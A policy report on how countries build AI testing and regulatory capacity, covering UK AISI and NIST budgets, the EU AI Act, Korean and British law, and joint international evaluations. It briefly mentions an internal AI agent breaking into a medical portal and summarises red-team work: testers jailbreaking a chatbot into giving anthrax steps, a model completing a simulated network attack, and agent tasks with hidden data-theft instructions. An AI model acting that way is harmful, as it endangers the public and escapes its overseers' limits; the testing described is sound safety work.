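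The New York Times gave a total of £360 million without breaking it down. The £66 million and the £240 million add up to £306 million, and the remaining £54 million may be what the institute spent in its first years. The newspaper's total can't include the extra £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which came out in October, because the newspaper published its total while Keir Starmer was still prime minister. If the institute spends the £120 million over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million a year to £100 million.

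The American figures are closer together. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the allocation for the centre, which is part of the standards agency NIST, at $10 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $11.0 million and a request for $28.0 million in 2027. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when Gates and Szakal presented their update in June. Later that month a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

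The comparison with Britain makes the American effort look smaller than it is, because the American centre can draw on colleagues elsewhere in NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 posts and $56 million for all of the agency's AI work in 2026. But governments can lose expertise much faster than they can hire it. NIST reported that it had shrunk by about 420 employees by May 2025, mostly through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff.

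### What the money pays for

Salaries are a smaller part of the cost than one might expect. UK AISI staff other than its leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times. Paying 100 technical staff that maximum would cost £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the 2025/26 budget. Pensions and pay for policy and operations staff add to this, but are unlikely to account for most of the rest of the budget.

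Computing is the cost a new institute is most likely to underestimate. When an AI agent attempts a long task, such as breaking into a network, every step uses computing time, and the testers must decide when to stop paying for more. If they stop too early, they may record a failure on a task the model would have finished with ten times the budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

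To take invented numbers, suppose an institute tests five models on twenty tasks, with ten attempts at each task, and each attempt costs $500. The 1,000 attempts would cost $500,000. Allowing ten times as much computing per attempt would raise that to $5 million, about the whole annual budget the table lists for Australia. A small institute would have to test fewer models, test for fewer dangers, or limit the computing and accept that its results may understate the danger.

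The British AI Security Institute's budget of £66 million a year leaves out some of this cost. The institute lists priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion, most of which that budget can't have paid for. A country with the same budget but no such computers would need to rent them.

Testing agents also takes more labour than testing chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. The agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, and testers will find it only if they examine every step.

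Some tests need expertise and facilities that an ordinary ministry doesn't have. To judge whether a model's instructions for a biological weapon would work, a tester has to know the right answer, and few people outside defence laboratories and intelligence agencies do. UK AISI gets this expertise from other parts of the British state. According to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, and has a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. The same announcement, from February 2025, ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech, so a foreign government that relies on UK AISI should not expect its reports to cover such subjects.

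Staff also spend time negotiating access agreements with developers and protecting the companies' secrets. DSIT (2026) reports that the institute has agreements with the major frontier developers.

Finding a danger also costs less than fixing it. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in British infrastructure, and £60 million for a programme to improve the country's cyber defences. Either amount would have covered most of a year of UK AISI's costs. A country that pays to find dangers gets much less for its money if it has nobody to repair its power companies' software.

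### Hiring people, and how long it takes

No government can match what AI companies pay. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions, according to The New York Times, and some call the job a "tour of duty". The institute can offer them work on unreleased models and, at least until 2026, could also offer a good chance that ministers would listen. A country without early access to models would have less to attract the same people, many of whom would have to move there. It might do better to hire software security specialists, statisticians and doctors who already live in the country, and to train them.

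Britain built its capacity quickly. UK AISI grew out of a government taskforce that began work in mid-2023, and by December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). That is little more than one a month. The institute published its best-known result, on Mythos Preview, nearly two and a half years after it launched. Britain started with a large AI research community, a strong intelligence agency and a prime minister who took a personal interest, so other countries would probably need more than two or three years to build similar capacity.

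### What has UK AISI produced?

UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest example of what the money bought. The institute had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate well. If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 7 to 65 percent. The exact rate matters less for a warning, because an attacker can try again. At 30 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. A real company might notice the failed attempts and block the rest, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against a well-defended network. It does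 support the conclusion that a model could now carry out a long attack by itself, and the institute published the result six days after Anthropic announced the model.

UK AISI also tests safeguards by trying to get models to give help they're supposed to refuse. The New York Times watched four UK AISI experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used a program to send it thousands of varied questions, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

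The institute sends these findings to the developers, and the UK government claims that this strengthens safeguards in real systems. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards, instead of patching them, because of one weakness that government testers found. The American centre, which has a fraction of the British budget, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day.

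Outsiders can't check much of this. The developers chose which fixes to describe, and UK AISI keeps a lot of its research private. The New York Times agreed not to name the model that gave the anthrax recipe, so the model's users don't know whether the company has fixed it. A fix may also stop one attack but not a slightly different one. Some of these companies run large testing teams, which might have found the same weaknesses later. It is unclear whether any developer has delayed a launch because of what the institute found.

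Even UK AISI's level of access is uncertain. The institute describes its access to companies' development methods as privileged, but The New York Times reports that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if the companies discuss some methods with the institute and withhold the rest.

UK AISI also gives the British government advice from a body that doesn't sell AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it. He was relying on a letter in which UK AISI warned of "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and saw no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He also spoke to the heads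 of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. Without the institute, he would have had only the companies' word for how serious the problem was.

The institute's software may prove its most useful product for other countries. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A new team can therefore start with working tools on its first day.

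### Four levels of capacity

A government can build national capacity on a much smaller scale than Britain's institute. The ranges below are estimates based mainly on the cost of one technical post in Britain and the United States.

| Level | What the staff can do | Staff (estimate) | Cost per year, US$ million (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical reading | Judge foreign reports and explain them to ministries | 3–8 | 0.5–2 |
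| Testing released models | Check public and open-weight models for national needs | 10–30 | 3–18 |
| Testing before release | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before the public gets a model | 20–120 | 10–110 |
| Regulating with legal powers | Demand information, investigate and impose penalties | 30–100 more | 5–30 more |

Testing models before release would cost an estimated $500,000 to $900,000 a post, based on US and UK budgets. NIST's $56 million for AI works out at about $600,000 for each of its 93 posts, and the 34 posts it wants to add in 2027 would cost about $470,000 each. UK AISI's budget works out at $880,000 for each of 100 technical staff, which is somewhat too high because the institute has more than 100 and also pays for other staff and research grants. These averages include computing and other costs besides salaries. Teams that test only released models need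 less security and can start with cheaper tests, so the estimate for them is $300,000 to $600,000 a post. The estimate is $150,000 to $250,000 for people who mainly read and advise, and up to $300,000 for lawyers and investigators. Where salaries are low, the true cost could fall below these ranges.

**Critical reading** would catch many problems in test results. A competent reader of the Mythos Preview result would ask how many attempts the testers made, how much computing they allowed, and whether they tested the version that local banks are buying. In a country of nine million people, a team that did this for $2 million a year would cost each resident about 22 cents a year. The team could be useful within a few months, but it couldn't produce evidence that nobody else has collected, such as how well a model answers medical questions in the national language.

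A team that tests released models needs only a subscription or a downloaded open-weight model for access. To test a model's medical answers, the team would write questions with local doctors, have the answers marked by people who don't know which model wrote them, and repeat the test when the developer updates the model. It could also use a capable open-weight model to look for weaknesses in copies of the government's own websites. Building such a team within a year seems reasonable if it uses existing tools. Its main limitation is that criminals can start using a new model on the same day as the testers.

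**Testing before release** gives a country earlier warning, but only if the developer agrees to provide the model. The range is wide because a team of twenty could study one danger, such as cyberattacks, while UK AISI covers several. CAISSI's $11 million is near the bottom, and CAISSI has the advantage of being in the developers' home country. A budget like Britain's would cost a country of nine million nearly $10 per person and would not guarantee access. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it did not get Mythos Preview when UK AISI did. Its powers to demand information from developers and fine them only began to apply in August 2026. A government considering paying for this level should ask for written access commitments before it hires most of the staff.

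Regulating with legal powers is a different kind of work. It involves drafting orders, collecting evidence that will stand up in court, and defending decisions there. A country can do it without being able to test models before release. A regulator with ten technical staff and thirty lawyers and investigators could require a developer to hand over documents, check them against tests of the released model, and fine companies that operate in the country. On the same assumptions, this would cost roughly $8 million to $15 million a year. It may well take longer to set up than a testing team, because parliament has to pass the law first.

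### Who influences the testers?

A testing institute needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them learned their skills at the companies it tests. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times later estimated that it could soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money to avoid a conflict of interest.

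Staff can sell shares to remove an existing conflict of interest, but the prospect of a future job is harder to control. Somebody who earns £145,000 testing a company's models may hope to work there in three years for much more. That hope could lead them to describe a borderline result a little more gently, even if they don't suppress anything. A waiting period before staff join a company they have tested would reduce the risk but make recruitment harder, since the institute already asks people to accept a large pay cut. Keeping staff out of decisions about a former or likely future employer has a smaller downside, though a very small team may not have anyone to replace them.

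Industry money is another source of influence. UK AISI leads a research fund of more than £15 million whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The credits are a cheap way to get computing, and the lab's scientists will need good models. But British ministers may be slower to confront two companies that supply so much of the lab's resources.

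Because the relationship is voluntary, UK AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing a company, which may make the next model harder to get. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute relies on developers' goodwill, and its temporary loss of access in September showed how little it could do when the American government intervened. Mint's columnist, writing for Bloomberg, therefore wants the British government to give the institute real authority. That would reduce its dependence on goodwill, but companies might share less than they do now if the institute could punish them.

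There is some evidence that AI companies have not captured UK AISI. It has reported finding serious gaps in every leading model, which is unlikely to have pleased them. Its letter to Burnham is weaker evidence, because leading people at Anthropic have given similar warnings. The Mythos Preview result is also weaker evidence, because it broadly supported Anthropic's account of how powerful the model was. A harder test would be publishing a critical report on a named model's safeguards just as the company was trying to sell the model.

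In the United States, the influence may come from politicians. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to two presidential advisers, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. His office reportedly made the request to keep new models from British testers. A White House official said the move was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and it may do that. It would also put the people who assess American models closer to an administration that wants American AI to dominate the market.

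Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten countries besides Britain that have set up similar institutes. If each spends most of its budget measuring how well the same English-language model attacks the same kind of network, governments will pay many times for nearly the same answer. Some repetition is useful, because two teams with different tools can reach different results, and a country that repeats one important test learns how far to trust the tests it doesn't repeat. Burnham has offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A small institute that accepts this help, or takes part in joint tests, could spend most of its money on tests involving the national language and power grid.

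## Can a country bind foreign developers through its own law?

UK AISI tests unreleased models because developers let it. A law could remove the need for permission. Any parliament can pass one that orders a Californian company to hand over documents, test a model or report an accident, but making the company obey is harder. Its staff, computers and most of its money are in another country, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments. The country that passed the law therefore has to enforce it through what the company has or wants there.

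### How a law applies to a company abroad

Legislators start by choosing an event inside the country that brings a company under the law, usually a sale. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to give an early warning of severe incidents within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer in Britain or the United States has this duty if it places its product on the EU market, even if it has no European office. Standalone cloud services generally fall outside the Act, so a model that runs inside a household robot could come under it, while the same model on a website may not.

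A law can also bind a company because of where its users are. The EU Kids Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September, would apply to any company whose service has users in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. Stephenson Harwood's *Data And Cyber Update* (2026) lists general chatbots and AI companions among the services it would cover.

A law triggered by the wrong event can miss the companies legislators had in mind. The House of Lords voted by 203 to 148 to make it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. According to de Wolfe in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, a minister objected that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK. The amendment's sponsor named three chatbots in the debate, and two of them, ChatGPT and Gemini, are American.

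Many laws require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. This gives the regulator someone to send orders to, so the company can't claim it never received them. However, the representative may be only a law firm, and seizing the firm's property would put little pressure on the developer.

Fines based on worldwide turnover can be large enough to worry a foreign developer, but only if it has assets in the country or wants to keep selling there. Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, has little reason to pay its European fines. French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities have fined it more than €90 million in total for collecting Europeans' photographs. Clearview replied to the Dutch fine that it had no customers or place of business in the EU. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb complained that the company was ignoring the regulators.

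The remaining option is to restrict the product. A regulator can order hospitals to stop using it, or app stores and cloud companies to stop offering it. Those businesses do have local offices and assets, so they will probably comply even if the developer does not.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. A developer from outside the EU must first appoint a representative there, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

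The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 training operations only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the Commission can designate a model below it. This flexibility matters because training is not the only way to make a model more capable. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computing on each answer. The second design would fall below the EU threshold.

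Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in several steps:

1. It can ask the developer for documents and information, and may hold a structured discussion with the company beforehand.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other means, including the source code.
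3. It can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving misleading answers or refusing access is enough for a fine.

A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, but few of those models will still be at the frontier by then.

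It makes sense for the Commission to begin with an information request, because a request takes little effort and shows whether a full evaluation is worthwhile. The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so outsiders may not learn what it first asked for, or from which companies, until a dispute reaches a formal decision.

These powers might not have got the EU early access to Mythos Preview, because a developer with no European customers for a model can argue that it has not placed the model on the EU market. It is also unclear how the Act applies to models that companies use only internally. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the Act covers internal use of AI systems, with narrow exceptions, but notes that nobody has worked out what this requires in practice. This gap is important because the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an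 internal one at the time.

### South Korea's lighter version

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for example if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year or averages a million daily users in Korea.

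The heaviest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system for managing incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct or stop a violation.

Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. For a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum is $1.5 billion, or 75,000 times as much. A company that ignored a Korean order to stop would risk the same small fine, so the Act alone gives it little financial reason to comply. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, in which it would not impose fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as a death.

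The Act may still influence companies that want good relations with the Korean government or that sell to cautious Korean businesses. It also gives officials a named person to contact and a legal basis for asking questions. The National Assembly can raise the fine later, but for now the Act is much closer to a reporting system than to the EU's regime.

| | EU | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
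| Main law | AI Act | AI Basic Act | Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an AI clause proposed in October 2026 |
| What brings a foreign developer under it | Placing a model on the EU market | Conduct that affects Korean users or the Korean market | Disputed; probably a link to a cyber incident or an essential service |
| Training threshold for the heaviest duties | 10^25 operations, with exceptions both ways | 10^26 operations | None reported |
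| Local representative | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes, above a certain size | None reported for AI developers |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | 30 million won | Not clear for the AI clause |
| Fines available | Since 2 August 2026 | After a grace period of at least a year | Not yet |

### What is Britain proposing?

Britain has no law specifically on frontier AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules from 2018 for essential services such as energy, water and health. At first, it was not clear whether the Bill covered AI models. In August, the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) included a proposal from Baroness Kidron to add "an AI product or service" to one definition, in order to find out whether the Bill applied to chatbots.

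The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. It presented the new power as a way to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, and will set out the details in secondary legislation after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators describe the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, claims that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make them test their own models, and punish them for refusing. Smith reasons that if an energy company uses a model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the Bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power, which would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of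 oversight or control" of an AI agent.

Miller describes what triggers the power and Smith describes what ministers could do with it, so they may be describing different things. But Miller's account is closer to the government's stated purpose, and Smith's includes some speculation about how ministers would use the Bill. A developer that sells a subscription to an energy company is plausibly a supplier, but it is less obvious that a Chinese company becomes one because somebody downloaded its open-weight model.

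Ministers have not made the clause's scope much clearer. When MPs debated the Bill in November, Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, and the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, also points out that reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the Bill as "upcoming" at the start of December.

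Even read generously, the clause seems designed for investigating accidents. It would help if a foreign company's agent broke into a British hospital and the government needed the company's records. It is not clear that the clause would have got UK AISI a copy of Mythos 5.1. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposed.

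The government also rejected a "kill switch" proposed by Lord Clement-Jones. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, it reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere. This is a good argument about attacks from abroad but a weak one about harms from local use. Ministers may accept some of this criticism. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

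On 18 November, a committee of MPs went much further. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's framework. Among them, it found that before a model's release Britain has no statutory right to see it, no independent check on the developer's safety claims and too little control over the company's internal use of it. After release, Britain lacks mandatory incident reporting, a power to halt deployment and adequate remedies for victims. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, which would include open-weight models.

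The MPs recommend a general duty on developers to prevent harm, along with targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. That duty would be as hard to enforce abroad as any other rule, and a British court might also have to decide what a company in San Francisco should have foreseen.

By convention the government has two months to reply to a committee, which gives it until 18 January 2027. Andy Burnham's statement on 1 December was not a formal reply, but it suggests he prefers measures that rely on companies and other governments agreeing. 10 Downing Street announced that he had asked the companies to be transparent and had offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

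### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Britain is not unusual in relying on voluntary cooperation. Schwab and colleagues read the primary texts of laws, guidance, strategies and proposals in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and sorted the individual provisions into four areas: assessing systemic risks; evaluating models; prohibiting certain uses or abilities and detecting breaches; and reporting serious incidents. They recorded who had each duty, whether it was legally binding, and where they had confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule in an area.

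Sixteen of the twenty had a provision in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had one in all four. But only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22 percent of all provisions were in binding law. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Most definitions were in strategies and guidance, where a vague or mistaken definition has the fewest consequences.

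The 22 percent is a share of provisions and does not measure how well a country protects people. A country with two strong provisions in a statute and eight aspirations in a national strategy would score 20 percent, and deleting the strategy would raise its score. Schwab and colleagues' finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models is more informative. This finding is compatible with South Korea's law, since a developer can assess and reduce risks without running the kind of structured test they count as evaluation.

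The study is a working paper that describes the law as of 30 July 2026, and its dataset is still changing. Experts helped verify the findings for individual countries, but the records for individual provisions are available only on request, so readers can't easily check how Schwab and colleagues coded a particular clause. The overall pattern is probably more reliable than the exact percentage. Some of that pattern may change soon, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting rules for developers that are among the most demanding in the sample.

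### Leicht's case against trying

Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He accepts that a rule about access to a vital market can change development, but expects politics to prevent governments from enforcing the rule once it becomes burdensome.

Leicht argues that this kind of regulation works best the first time, when officials can settle the details quietly and companies build their compliance systems before anyone powerful objects. The EU's privacy law had that advantage. AI now has the attention of presidents and voters, so a company that dislikes a foreign rule can ask Washington for help early. He expects even a Democratic administration to be unenthusiastic about Europeans regulating American AI companies.

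Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. A government has limited influence over the United States, and if it uses that influence on frontier safety, it has less for trade, defence or access to the models. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety rules as European imports. At home, safety advocates lose credibility if they seem to be asking their country to sacrifice for the rest of the world. He would rather these advocates helped their governments defend against misuse and prepare for economic disruption.

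Schwab and colleagues reply mainly that the sceptics have lacked good data on what these countries have enacted. They argue that governments can close domestic gaps before the world agrees on which AI abilities to prohibit. Many of these gaps have little to do with controlling American laboratories. A country can require its own banks to report incidents involving AI, or give its health regulator the power to act on a bad test result, without asking a developer to change how it trains its models. Leicht would probably agree with much of this, since he also thinks deployment is where middle powers can get results.

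That leaves the duties on developers themselves, and there is some evidence that developers comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. But the code partly describes what companies already do, so the signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond if the Commission demanded something expensive.

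Orders about particular products are better evidence, because the companies had to change something. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data in training, and an age check. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation at about the same time. X, the social network that offers Grok, then restricted the editing of such images, and Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about three weeks.

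None of the companies is known to have retrained a model because of these orders. They changed settings, filters and notices, in some cases only where the law required it. So Leicht may be right about training but too pessimistic about how much protection a country can get from foreign companies without changing the training. His main prediction, that the United States will block a costly demand on a frontier developer, is still untested because the Commission's powers are only a few months old.

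### What assertion costs

A developer can respond to a demanding law by launching late or staying away. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the AI Act can't directly explain the British delays, though some companies may treat Europe as one region. The Act may explain only part of the EU delays, because privacy and competition law also matter. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU, mainly over uncertainty about privacy law.

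The harm from a delay depends on which model is late. A two-month wait for a slightly better writing assistant is a nuisance, but the same wait could be dangerous if the model finds weaknesses in hospital software and attackers abroad already have it.

A small country can roughly estimate how much it can demand. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer earns $60 million a year in a country of nine million people and keeps half of it as profit. It will probably accept a rule that costs $5 million a year, since it would still make $25 million. If the rule costs $40 million, it loses money by staying, and a larger fine only gives it another reason to leave. Concern about setting an example for other countries may lead the company to accept a more expensive rule, or to refuse even the $5 million one. Providing documents it has already written for the EU would cost it very little, while retraining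 a model could easily cost more than the whole market is worth.

A country that regulates American developers may also face pressure from Washington. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. A government therefore can't count on Washington staying out of its disputes with technology companies. But these disputes concerned taxes and platforms, so they don't show that a country would face tariffs for asking to see a safety test. A rule that applies equally to American, Chinese and domestic models would be easier to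 defend.

When a company ignores an order that a regulator cannot enforce, the regulator may find it harder to persuade the next company to comply. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone could still download its open-weight models.

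South Korea's privacy regulator got further. DeepSeek appointed a Korean representative and, in February 2025, suspended new downloads of its app on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator's own analysis found that the app had been sending data, including what users typed, to other companies abroad. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April. Koreans who already had the app could keep using it during the suspension, so the protection was limited. But because the regulator had analyzed the app itself, it could say precisely what had to change.

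### Legal powers and technical staff need each other

A power to demand documents is of limited use to an agency that can't judge them. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a simulated power company in ten attempts. A lawyer can confirm that the company filed the report on time, but it takes a technical evaluator to notice that the testers stopped each attempt after an hour, or tested a version with stronger safeguards than the one on sale. Developers will soon learn that a regulator without such an evaluator can punish them for failing to file a report but not for filing a misleading one.

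An agency can hire outside experts to run tests, as the EU's law allows. It still needs a few of its own staff to decide what the experts should test and judge whether they have done it well, and it may have trouble finding experts who have never worked for the developers. Weak expertise also makes legal action riskier, because a company that challenges an order in court will bring its own engineers.

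Technical staff without legal powers, by contrast, depend on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that UK AISI will get access to new models, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will be done when UK AISI and a company disagree about safety. Schwab and colleagues found hardly any evaluation bodies with the power to act on what they find, so UK AISI is typical in lacking it.

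Giving the testing institute enforcement powers could make developers less open with it. A country can avoid some of this by keeping the institute separate from the regulator and setting out in law how the two work together. The institute would pass serious findings to the regulator, which would have to act on them within a fixed time or publish its reasons for not acting. The regulator could demand access if a developer refused to give it voluntarily. Developers might still become more guarded, knowing that the institute's findings could lead to an order, but they would also know that they could not avoid the regulator by refusing to cooperate.

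## How can countries share the work?

Few receiving countries can afford both good evaluators and a regulator with legal powers. Governments can share the cost by testing models together, exchanging results, or giving foreign decisions some force in their own law. They have made the most progress on joint testing.

### The international network

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

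The network's aims have narrowed since governments agreed to create it in Seoul in May 2024. According to DSIT's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, members would share information about models and their risks, and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network started work that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it took its present name, made Britain its coordinator and committed itself to the science of measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its published work is about how to test models and hardly mentions incidents.

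Members have published three joint tests:

| Date | Models | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests and jailbreaks in ten languages, plus a cybersecurity strand | Singapore for the languages; Australia and Japan repeated parts |
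| July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents, in the fraud and leaks strand | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, plus a cybersecurity strand | Singapore for fraud and leaks; three members, including the UK and the EU AI Office, for cybersecurity |

The 2024 test was a trial run in which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had the three teams record settings, such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers, so that members could see how much these choices affected the results.

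Singapore led the language strand of the February 2025 test, which examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Members translated 699 English prompts, some harmful and some innocent, into nine languages. Singapore's institute ran both models on Moonshot, its own testing software. Each partner then marked the answers in one to three languages. Another AI model marked them too, so that members could see whether software could replace the human markers.

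*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Kiswahili, Cantonese and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning but still supplied part of the harmful instructions, which a laboratory testing only in English would have missed.

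The July 2025 test was harder because the models had to act as well as answer. Members gave them simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, while others were innocent but involved opening a file with a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 percent (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

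These pass rates measure more than danger, because a model also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. In English, models failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, so a pass rate of 40 percent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

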